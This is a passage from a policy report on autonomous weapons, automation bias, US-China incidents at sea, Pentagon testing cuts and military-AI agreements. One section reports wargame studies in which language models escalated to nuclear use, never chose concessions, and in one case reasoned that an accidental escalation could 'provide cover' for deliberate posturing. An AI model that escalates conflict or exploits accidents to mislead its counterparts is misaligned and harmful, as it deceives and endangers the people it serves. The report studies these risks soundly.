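Her overall accuracy is the average of 70 and 43 percent, or about 57 percent. Real targeting software should be much better than random, so following it will often improve her accuracy. The danger is that she follows it just as readily in the conditions where it fails.

Training and design can change how people respond to automation. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared two American air-defense systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis, and found that the two services approached automation differently. They argued that an organization's training and procedures affect how far its crews defer to a machine. Comparing two cases can't isolate the effect of training as an experiment could, but these cases involve real weapons and their crews.

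Even a well-trained officer needs time, and critics at the September hearing that Oliverio covered feared there would be too little. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and an officer needs ten minutes to check one properly, she can check only six an hour. Her commander must then find nine more officers, attack fewer targets or let her approve the other 54 without checking them, and in all three cases a person has formally approved every strike.

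A military can measure whether its operators provide real control by planting mistakes in an exercise. It could insert 100 civilian trucks that the software has labeled as tanks and count how many the operators reject. If 2 percent of the software's recommendations are normally wrong, operators who catch half of the mistakes cut the error rate to 1 percent, while operators who catch one in 20 cut it only to 1.9 percent and add almost nothing except delay. The military should also count how many real tanks the operators reject, since operators who reject everything would catch every mistake.

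Such an exercise would help American officials show that a weapon allows appropriate human judgment, and it would help Chinese officials show that people can really intervene. The two militaries could share the method but would keep the scores secret, because an enemy that learned that operators approve nearly everything would know it only had to fool the software.

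## Unintended engagements between autonomous systems

When targeting software makes a mistake that the operator doesn't notice, a military may hit its own trucks. It can then investigate and stop using the software. But if it hits a rival's vessel, the rival has to decide, perhaps within minutes, whether the attack was an accident or the start of a war.

The South China Sea is a likely place for an unintended engagement. The Straits Times' *Commercial sea drone captures footage of Chinese warship in Philippine waters* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a small California company said one of its sea drones had filmed a Chinese warship at close range in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. In October, China's military sent forces to watch an American warship near a disputed shoal, according to gCaptain's *China Sends Naval Forces to Monitor US Warship Near Disputed Shoal* (2026). If the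 vessels in such encounters are armed and partly autonomous, a fight that neither government wants could start in at least four ways.

| What goes wrong | What the vessel's own commander sees | How the other side might read it |
|---|---|---|
| The software takes a harmless boat for an attacker | A target report that looks the same as a correct one | An unprovoked attack |
| Two vessels react to each other faster than people can intervene | A burst of alerts about a fight that is already over | A rival that escalated at every step |
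| A malfunction sends the vessel across a boundary or fires its gun | A vessel off course, or no signal at all | An order from the top, perhaps to test its resolve |
| An enemy provokes an error with a decoy, false satellite signals or a sudden approach | What looks like a real attack, or a vessel that seems to be inside its own area | Aggression, even if one of its own units set the trap without telling the capital |

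### Mistaken identity in Iraq

The most thoroughly investigated cases of mistaken identity occurred during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Army batteries firing Patriot air-defense missiles destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew.

Late on 22 March, a British Tornado jet was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's radar picked it up. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defense, as their rules allowed, and killed the jet's pilot and navigator.

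The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered types from all over the world and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the jet's crew. The battery had not loaded one of the two sets of identification codes. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery and knew little about other aircraft in the area. The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and trust the system. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course. American investigators concluded the battery's crew had followed existing procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet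 Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Two days later, according to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, says that an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery in the belief that it was an enemy missile site. Both belonged to the same coalition, and each had reason to think the other was about to attack.

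The following week, a Patriot missile destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile. Hawley, an Army researcher, notes in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) that American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion, two of them friendly aircraft. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked. According to Hawley, the developers never fully fixed the problem, and the Army did not cover it in operators' training.

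The Patriot's error rate differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per sortie or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so two mistakes amount to one for every 20,500 sorties. But there were only nine enemy missiles to shoot at, so the same two mistakes made up 18 percent of the engagements. In a tense but peaceful sea, nobody is attacking anyone, so every attack the software proposes is a mistake. Even software that misjudges only one vessel in 20,500 will eventually propose an attack if it sees enough vessels.

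The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over the Patriot air defense system, because its largely automatic mode suited heavy missile attacks better than skies full of friendly aircraft. The US Army had its own reasons to make that change, which would benefit its pilots whatever any rival did.

### Half a minute near a shoal

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to think. Two autonomous systems reacting to each other may leave people much less time.

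Suppose an American and a Chinese patrol vessel, both uncrewed and armed with machine guns, meet head-on near a disputed shoal, which is to the American vessel's right. Each vessel follows rules that its navy considers defensive.

In this invented example, an American autonomous vessel turns right to avoid a head-on collision, as international rules require. If another vessel keeps approaching, it tracks that vessel with its targeting radar, but it shoots only if someone else shoots first. A Chinese autonomous vessel stays between unfamiliar vessels and a shoal. If another vessel locks a targeting radar on it, it fires a warning burst into the water, and it shoots to hit only if something hits it. Satellite messages take two seconds in each direction.

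| Second | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The vessels detect each other 1,200 meters apart. They are closing at 20 meters a second, so they will collide in a minute. |
| 4 | The American vessel turns right, toward the shoal. |
| 6 | The Chinese vessel turns left to stay between the American vessel and the shoal. They are still on a collision course. |
| 10 | The American vessel switches on its targeting radar and alerts its operator. |
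| 12 | The American operator receives the alert. The Chinese vessel detects the radar and alerts its own operator. |
| 14 | The Chinese operator receives the alert. |
| 15 | The Chinese vessel fires a warning burst. |
| 16 | The American vessel detects gunfire and shoots back. |
| 17 | The Chinese vessel, now hit, shoots at the American vessel. |
| 21 | The American vessel stops transmitting. |
| 32 | The American operator, who needed 20 seconds to understand the first alert, orders the vessel to turn away. |

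The American vessel's operator would have had to send an order by second 14, two seconds after seeing the first alert, to stop the vessel from shooting back. The Chinese operator could not have prevented the warning burst, because even an order sent the instant the alert appeared would have arrived a second after the burst.

Nothing malfunctioned, but each side's accurate account makes the other look like the aggressor. An American commander who studies the vessel's log will see that a Chinese vessel blocked a lawful turn and opened fire. A Chinese commander will see that an American vessel turned toward the shoal, aimed a targeting radar and shot at a vessel that had only given a warning.

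CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) suggests that encounters could be stable if every country programmed its autonomous systems to fire only after being fired on. Here, both navies could claim to have done so, but the American software treats a warning burst as an attack while the Chinese software treats it as a message, so a rule against firing first has to define what counts as firing.

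Either navy could have prevented the fight by itself. If the Chinese vessel had needed an operator's approval to fire warning shots, or the American vessel had needed approval to return fire, the shooting would never have started or would have stopped after one burst. The American operator's order to turn away would then have arrived at second 34, in time to avoid a collision. In peacetime, a navy whose vessel waits for approval would at worst lose an uncrewed boat.

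Stock markets offer a limited analogy. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, partly because automated trading programs were reacting to one another's sales. The crash shows that programs can together produce a result none of their owners wanted. But an exchange can halt all trading and cancel some trades afterward, and nobody has comparable power over two navies. The traders also weren't trying to deter one another. The crash is therefore a reason to test how autonomous vessels interact, but it is weak evidence of how often they would fight.

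### Malfunctions and provocations

If a sailor fires without orders, the sailor's government can investigate, punish the sailor and tell the other side what happened. CNAS notes that governments already struggle to tell whether a rival's forces acted on orders. With an autonomous vessel, governments also have to work out whether anyone intended what it did.

A government whose vessel attacked because of a malfunction may have to offer compensation or open the vessel's records to be believed, since a government that ordered an attack and regretted it might make the same claim.

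A rival may also provoke an uncrewed system on purpose to learn how it is programmed, as CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) points out. For instance, a Chinese navy speedboat could charge at an uncrewed American vessel once a week and record the distance at which the vessel aims its gun. This would give the Chinese navy useful intelligence, but if a software update made the vessel quicker to fire, it could shoot at the speedboat on the next charge.

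People have also interfered with drones directly. According to the United States, a Russian military aircraft harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper drone over the Black Sea in March 2023 and then collided with it, and the drone crashed in international waters. A person was flying the Reaper remotely, so the collision was not a failure of autonomy. In a 2024 report, CNAS doubted that confidence-building measures would have prevented the collision, because they can't stop a state that wants to violate them.

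No one died in the Black Sea incident, which probably made it easier for the United States to avoid a military response. The same report describes uncrewed systems as a possible "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, since a government can risk or attack one without endangering lives. The lower stakes can keep a crisis small, but they may also tempt governments to attack drones more often.

No publicly confirmed clash has involved two rival autonomous systems attacking each other without a person's decision. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because militaries tend to keep such failures secret and an outsider who saw two drones collide could not readily tell whether anyone was steering them. The Patriot incidents and the Black Sea collision all involved people on at least one side, so the evidence about machines fighting machines comes mostly from games.

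### What wargames and experiments have found

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which the players had AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their systems to show resolve. In real life this would be a poor signal, because a rival can't see how much autonomy a system has. RAND concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals that deterrence depends on, especially attempts to de-escalate. But the study was exploratory, and one wargame can show how a crisis might escalate but not how likely that is.

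CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a more reassuring result from crisis games in early 2023. Researchers randomly varied how the rival great power used AI and found no observable effect on strategy. This is compatible with RAND's finding, since CSIS studied how people respond to a rival that may have advanced AI, while RAND's players lost control because machines were acting for them.

More recent experiments have tested language models as decision-makers. After the clash near the shoal, officers on both sides might ask a language model to compare possible responses, and its advice could affect whether the fight spreads.

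Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. None ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All three are older models now, and their successors may behave differently.

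Payne also programmed the games to occasionally replace a player's choice with a more aggressive one and notify only that player. These accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate escalation. Claude once reasoned that its own accident "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident intensified a choice that was already extreme. The games suggest that an accident is most dangerous when both sides are already close to all-out war, and that the side responsible may try to exploit it instead of explaining it.

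An earlier experiment by Rivera and colleagues raised similar concerns. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five models in the experiment showed early escalation, though they chose peaceful actions more often than violent ones.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested how consistent AI models' advice on nuclear decisions is. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half on nuclear escalation and the rest on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the wording and the country being advised, and asked each of eight models every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models.

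The models often contradicted themselves, giving the same answer all five times in only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. An officer who asks once may therefore get a recommendation that the model would not repeat if asked again. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen et al., 2026) reports that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when prompted to reason in Japanese.

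It is unclear how much of this comes from the models and how much from the games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. When the players set their own goals, they avoided war, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only after one side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their game also differed from Payne's by letting players write their own moves instead of picking from a list, so they can't tell which difference mattered.

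Their objection is reasonable, but it doesn't make the models safe to rely on. Real officers do give their staff objectives, and "hold the shoal" is much closer to the version that ended in nuclear war than to the versions that ended peacefully.

Wargame experiments are more useful for finding specific weaknesses, such as inconsistent answers or a failure to recognize accidents, than for estimating the chance of war. A simulated leader has no cities to lose, and players in wargames tend to act more readily than real governments do. Researchers also can't compare the results with a real nuclear war, because no two nuclear powers have fought one.

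### An agreement on autonomous incidents

CNAS's 2021 paper proposes an "international autonomous incidents agreement", modeled partly on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. The proposed agreement would set rules for how autonomous ships and aircraft behave near another country's forces. Governments could also warn each other before sending such systems into disputed areas and set up a hotline for incidents.

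The proposal avoids one of the usual problems with controlling software, which is that rivals can't inspect each other's code. A Chinese officer can see whether an American vessel turns right when it should, so rules about everyday movement are fairly easy to check. Rules about shooting are harder to check, since nobody can see how a vessel will respond to a warning burst until someone fires one.

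Both militaries would gain from fewer accidents, and there has been some Chinese interest. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, called for the two countries to adopt confidence-building measures covering military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example. But either side could exploit the rules by provoking the other's vessels into breaking them, then publishing the video. An agreement would work better if it also banned deliberate provocation of uncrewed vessels, though the two governments would often disagree about what was deliberate.

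A hotline would have been too slow to stop the fight near the shoal, but it could have helped both governments interpret the fight afterward. To support this, an agreement might require each side to keep its vessel's records and exchange a basic timeline within a day. The timeline could cover movements, radio calls and shots, most of which the other side would already have observed. It could leave out how the software made its decisions.

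### Right-of-way rules

Ships and aircraft each have international rules for preventing collisions, but these rules assume that people are in charge. CNAS's 2024 report noted that the international bodies responsible then had only draft proposals for autonomous vessels and aircraft, and that existing US-China agreements on safety at sea would need amending to cover uncrewed ships.

Rival navies would both benefit if their vessels followed the same rules in the open ocean, because a collision damages both vessels, while giving way delays a vessel by a few minutes.

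Giving way can have much more serious consequences near a disputed shoal. If American vessels always turned aside, Chinese crews could steer them away from the shoal every day, and each retreat might look like acceptance of China's claim. American crews could do the same to Chinese vessels elsewhere. A vessel could avoid this by turning just far enough to prevent a collision and then returning to its route. Crews could still easily delay it, but they would have trouble driving it away permanently.

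The 2024 report also recommends radio frequencies for communication between crewed and uncrewed ships, and a promise not to blind each other's navigation and collision-avoidance sensors. The promise benefits both sides in peacetime because a blinded vessel endangers everyone nearby. In a crisis, each side would want to blind the drones watching its fleet, so this promise would probably be among the first to be broken.

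### Markings and signals

A vessel could use paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast to show how autonomous it is, so that other captains know not to expect a human decision from it. CNAS's 2021 paper describes several problems with this. A vessel can switch modes in the middle of a mission, and a navy has little reason to report the mode honestly. Operators have sometimes misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing, and foreign sailors would know less about those systems.

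A simpler marking might show only that nobody is on board. It stays accurate when the software changes modes, and it could discourage a rival from risking its own sailors' lives over an empty boat. But a rival might also feel freer to ram or seize the vessel, which would do more harm to the side with more uncrewed vessels.

The 2024 report also suggests a signal to show that an uncrewed system is out of control, similar to the two red lights, one above the other, that a ship displays when it can't maneuver. This would directly address the problem of a rival mistaking a malfunction for an order. A navy could abuse the signal by switching it on while deliberately sending a vessel into a rival's waters. That might work once, but if the navy's vessels kept signaling a loss of control in places useful to it, others would soon stop believing the signal. Using the signal honestly also carries a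 risk, because it shows the rival that the vessel is easy to capture.

### Areas closed to armed autonomous vessels

Rivals could also agree to keep armed autonomous systems out of certain places. At sea, a workable ban would have to cover every armed uncrewed vessel, including those under remote control, because outsiders can't tell whether a vessel is autonomous. A vessel's position is easy to observe, and an inspection from nearby may show whether it carries weapons. Small vessels, however, are hard to find and count.

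Autonomous systems are hardest to ban in the places where accidents would be most dangerous. According to CNAS's 2021 paper, a government may see staying out of a disputed area as weakening its claim or its freedom of navigation. A ban around a shoal near China's coast would also probably disadvantage the United States more, because China can send crewed ships there quickly while the United States has to bring them from farther away. China could then fill the area with crewed ships without breaking the ban.

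Rivals would find it easier to agree to keep armed drones away from commercial flight paths. Neither side would have to give up a territorial claim, and neither would gain much by cheating.

### Acting alone

Some of these rules may be worth following even if the other side doesn't. CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University, tested rules for uncrewed systems in a tabletop wargame. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the expert participants favored adopting the rules even if China refused to agree, or agreed and then ignored them. Rules on opening fire could also work if only one side followed them. In the invented encounter near the shoal, one vessel waiting for its operator would have been enough to prevent the exchange.

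The argument is weaker for closed areas, where a side that stays out alone leaves the area to its rival. It is also weaker for right-of-way rules near disputed territory, unless the vessel that gives way can return to its route.

CNAS's 2024 report recommends that the United States first make a unilateral declaration, coordinated with its allies, then seek small changes to its agreements with China, and later a broader set of rules. Either side could suspend the rules at any time, except for a ban on carrying nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed systems. The option to suspend makes the rules easier to accept, because neither navy would have to fight a war under peacetime restrictions. But either side might suspend them early in a crisis, when an accident would be most likely to start a war.

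## When competition weakens testing and control

A navy that suspends its rules for drone encounters early in a crisis usually does so because it fears losing time. The same fear can lead a military to cut testing in peacetime. In the three-case testing game, a state skips its tests if it expects a large enough advantage from fielding first, even when both sides would be better off if both tested. The best evidence on whether governments behave this way comes from the United States, where auditors, senators and reporters report much of what the Pentagon does.

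### Cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

The American armed services test their own weapons, and a service that has spent years developing a drone may be tempted to make its final trials easy. Partly to guard against this, a separate Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has overseen the services' tests and reported to Congress since 1983.

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to stop any work that was redundant or not required by law. The order limited the office to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, according to Breaking Defense. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he also ended contractors' support within seven days, unless the office's leaders asked for a review. Hegseth said the extra functions made it harder to field the best weapons quickly, and he expected to save $300 million a year.

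The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined the results a year later. Its report, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), found that the testing office had become less able to oversee tests. Staff who assess particular weapons said they had to cover more programs, or programs outside their expertise. They feared that troops would receive weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls". A commander may then discover a drone's fault only during a mission.

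GAO counted 89 authorized civilian posts in the office before the order and 30 just after it. Press counts of its earlier civilian staff vary. The lowest is 82 people, and the highest, in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), is 126 posts, 106 of them filled. The number of weapons programs the office oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, though some programs had been canceled or merged.

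The office also lost rank. Its deputy directors used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general when dealing with the services, but the reorganization gave their duties to lower-ranking staff. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office also missed a deadline to report to Congress.

Some staff told GAO they worried that the services could avoid certain tests by using a faster purchasing route called the middle tier of acquisition. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to require the office to oversee weapons bought that way.

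GAO's findings show a greater risk, but they don't show that any weapon has failed because of the cuts. Such failures might take years to appear. Hegseth also wanted to save money and reduce bureaucracy, so competition wasn't the only motive.

### Hegseth's memos on speed

In July 2025 Hegseth issued two memos that let commanders buy and test small drones themselves. He wanted them to treat the drones as consumable weapons instead of expensive aircraft. Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge* quotes his explanation that "our major risk is risk-avoidance." One advantage of this testing is that the soldiers who try out a drone will also depend on it. But a unit that tests its drones in a desert won't learn how they perform in snow.

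Hegseth was more explicit about competition in the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, issued on 9 January. He called military AI a race and told leaders to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment." He didn't define alignment, which in AI usually means how well a system's behavior matches what people intend.

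He also listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department had to eliminate "blockers". This could mean shortening the wait for a test range, which wouldn't reduce safety, or running fewer tests. A new Barrier Removal Board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement that isn't in law. Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not law, so the board might be able to waive its requirements, though the strategy doesn't mention the directive.

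The strategy requires AI suppliers to be able to deliver their newest models to the military within 30 days of public release. Testers can put thousands of questions to a language model in that time, but they would struggle to organize realistic exercises with the officers who will use it.

Managers of the strategy's seven leading projects must report progress every month. The department will measure how fast the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, but the public text includes no requirement to count errors or accidents. A manager who skips a test will look faster that month, and any resulting accident may happen after that manager has moved to another job.

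### What Trump's memorandum changed

Trump's June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, also orders national security agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It doesn't explain how to tell which barriers are unnecessary, but it does require "rigorous security and functionality measures", including testing, for AI across those agencies.

The memorandum gave the Pentagon, working through the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard test methods for review. It also called for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money, and for more research on reliability and control. Standard methods could make testing faster and better, for instance if the Navy relied on the Army's results instead of repeating the same trials. But officials have to publish the methods only "where appropriate", so outsiders may not be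 able to judge them.

Observers disagreed about whether the memorandum was cautious. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* pointed to restraints missing from the administration's earlier guidance. Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* welcomed the memorandum's plans to update military AI policies and recruit technical experts. But EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused it of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. Small Wars Journal noted that the memorandum promises "rigorous oversight" without specifying who will provide it.

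The Arms Control Association is right that the text is more careful than Hegseth's January strategy. But the Pentagon needs people to apply the better rules, and its latest budget request would cut the testing office's funding by two-thirds, according to Arms Control Today.

### Lives lost to delay and lives lost to accidents

Soldiers can also die while they wait for a weapon, which gives officials a serious argument for speed. Suppose a new gun that shoots down attack drones would save four soldiers a month. Testing it for six more months would mean 24 deaths that the gun could have prevented. If the tests have a 50% chance of stopping the gun from shooting down a friendly helicopter with ten people aboard, they would save five people on average. In that case, the army should field the gun now and continue testing while troops use it.

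If the army isn't fighting, delaying a weapon to test it causes no deaths, so the tests are clearly worthwhile. The case for speed is therefore strongest for defensive weapons that troops need immediately. It is weaker for a drone swarm meant for a possible war over Taiwan, although officials could argue that fielding it late might make that war more likely.

Hegseth has tried to speed up defenses against drones in particular. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the Pentagon's long approval process for buying and fielding such weapons. These weapons still need careful testing, because friendly drones and aircraft will often be in the same sky.

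Congress also demands speed. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticizes the military for its "lagging pace" in buying innovative technology and for being slow to learn from recent wars.

In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego raised concerns about the deaths that haste might cause. He asked about friendly fire, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies receive briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory. He also asked whether the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm, and requested answers within two weeks.

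Rushing tests could even slow the United States down. If it lost access to an allied airfield, one of the dangers Gallego raised, the delay would probably be far longer than the time the military had saved on testing.

In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defense official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". That overstates what the directive requires, since it permits some autonomous weapons. The official also said that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. Assigning responsibility this way does little to prevent accidents, though it makes clear who is accountable for them.

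### A new command for autonomous warfare

On 30 September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which will bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star officer. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. Hegseth said the lesson of Ukraine is the need for a system "that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wants soldiers to work directly with engineers and entrepreneurs, and units near the front to make more of the purchasing decisions.

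Under its memo of 30 November, the team was to send guidance to the armed forces by 4 December, consult Congress about the command's powers by 31 December, and nominate a commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary legislation. The approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers. The quoted mission doesn't mention testing or human control, though the command would still have to follow the Pentagon's rules on both.

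The command might improve testing by collecting failure reports from every service in one place. It might also weaken testing, because the same organization would buy the weapons, send them to troops and be judged by how many it delivered. The effect depends largely on whether anyone outside the command can see the test results and delay a weapon. The command's future is also uncertain because its start-up money is supposed to come from a budget bill that may not pass, Myers (2026) reported in October in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*.

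### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill would put the directive's review process and its standard of human judgment into law. The Barrier Removal Board could then no longer waive the process, because it can waive only requirements that aren't in law. The draft would also make the shrunken testing office responsible for ensuring that these systems work as expected against enemies who adapt.

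The Pentagon would have to record system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The near misses may be the most useful. If a drone almost attacks a friendly truck 50 times for every time it attacks one, developers who study near misses can find the fault long before anyone dies.

The provisions have support from both parties. Arms Control Today reports that the committee's Republican majority accepted text based largely on a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons. But the draft's ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions doesn't extend to choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which another Democrat had proposed including.

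To address a different gap, the House Armed Services Committee's version would have the Pentagon extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, which would cover software that generates target lists. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* called this a "big change".

None of this is law yet. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). Congress was still working on the bill in early December.

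### AI-assisted targeting in the Iran campaign

The American military's use of AI in targeting became a prominent issue in 2026, the year of the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Knowing that forces used a model in an operation doesn't tell us what the model did. It might have proposed targets, or it might have summarized documents for officers who chose the targets themselves.

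The same caution applies to claims that AI caused wrongful deaths in Iran. To establish this for a particular strike, investigators would need to know what the software recommended, what information it used, how officers checked the recommendation and whether they would have attacked anyway. If an old database lists a school as a barracks, software that relies on it might recommend bombing the school, but so might an analyst who looked up the building by hand. Without such evidence, a claim that AI caused the deaths is an allegation, and an official assurance that a person approved the strike doesn't disprove it.

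The Senate draft requires targeting records that would help future investigators, but the Pentagon may have fewer people to use them. Crow and Warren, two Democratic members of Congress, wrote a letter about departures among the staff who work to prevent and respond to civilian harm, drawing on a May 2026 evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general.

### China and Ukraine

The public record is too thin to show whether competition has weakened testing in China. In his memorandum, Trump accuses America's competitors of using military AI with little human oversight but gives no examples. The Chinese experts whom Bresnick studied worried about poor testing but still hoped to overtake the United States, so the PLA probably faces similar pressures. But China publishes no equivalent of GAO's staff counts, so the PLA could cut its testers by half without foreigners finding out.

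This difference in openness could make both sides less careful if each will test only when it expects the other to. Chinese officials can read that the Pentagon has cut its testing office, while American officials have little evidence that the PLA tests its weapons well, so each side has reason to doubt that the other will test.

Ukraine and Russia are under much greater pressure. CSIS reports that both already field software that helps select targets and direct force, and urges the United States to catch up. Soldiers quickly learn whether a drone reaches its target, but counting the civilians it hits by mistake is much harder, especially when jamming has cut off its video. There are no reliable public figures on how often this software makes mistakes or how much testing it had before soldiers first used it. Its use at the front therefore doesn't prove that either army skipped tests, or that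 the software is safe enough for use elsewhere.

### Which measures last

By January 2026 the testing office had regained 15 of its lost civilian posts. According to GAO's figures, these went mainly to certain areas, which gives some idea of which checks the Pentagon values most.

| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
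| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The cyber group is nearly back to its old size, while the land warfare group has about a quarter of its former posts. This fits the idea that militaries will keep paying for protection against enemy interference. The evidence is weak because the numbers are small and the office was also reorganizing for other reasons.

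Soldiers will probably keep checking for faults they can notice themselves. If a drone fails once in ten flights, a unit that flies it 100 times is almost certain to notice and will demand a better one. If the drone attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 flights, the same unit has only about a 10 percent chance of seeing it happen. Yet over 100,000 flights, a military should expect about 100 wrong attacks. Quick feedback from troops can therefore replace many ordinary trials, but not the long and expensive testing needed to find rare failures.

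Independent review is also easy to cut because its delays and salaries are visible immediately, while the accidents it prevents are not. Protections for civilians are even more vulnerable, because the people they help are outside the military and often can't report what happened to them. The departures of civilian-harm staff fit this pattern, though there isn't enough evidence to blame them on competition. Putting a requirement into law gives it some protection, since Hegseth aimed his cuts and waivers at requirements that aren't in law.

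Accidental attacks on a rival's ships would be rare, and their first victims would be foreign sailors. A military in a hurry is therefore likely to neglect the tests that could prevent them, even if it keeps testing whether its drones hit their targets.

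## The Political Declaration on military AI and China's absence

Governments that may later be tempted to drop a safety measure can try to protect it by promising one another to keep it. In 2023 the United States tried to organize such a promise with the Political Declaration, a non-binding text on military AI. A careful military would take most of its measures anyway. But China has not endorsed it, and by early 2026 the United States had stopped working on it.

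### Ten measures

The November 2023 text of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists ten measures, lettered A to J, and a separate set of commitments. The table sorts them by who gains when a military follows them.

| Measure | Would a military adopt it for its own benefit? | Does it mainly protect others? | Does it reveal information? |
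|---|---|---|---|
| A. Have the armed forces adopt these principles | Depends on the principle | No | No |
| B. Take steps such as legal reviews to follow the law of war, and consider using AI to protect civilians | Partly, since unlawful attacks can cost it allies | Yes | No |
| C. Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Yes | No | No |
| D. Minimize unintended bias | Partly, since biased software makes mistakes | Partly | No |
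| E. Make sure personnel take appropriate care | Yes | No | No |
| F. Let defense staff audit methods, data and documentation | Yes | No | Only to its own staff |
| G. Train users to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias | Yes | No | No |
| H. Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Yes | No | No |
| I. Test systems rigorously throughout their lives | Yes | No | No |
| J. Add safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate a system | Yes | No, though rivals gain too | No |
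| Separate commitment: endorse the text publicly and release "appropriate information" about carrying it out | Hardly | Yes, it reassures them | Yes, but each government chooses what to release |

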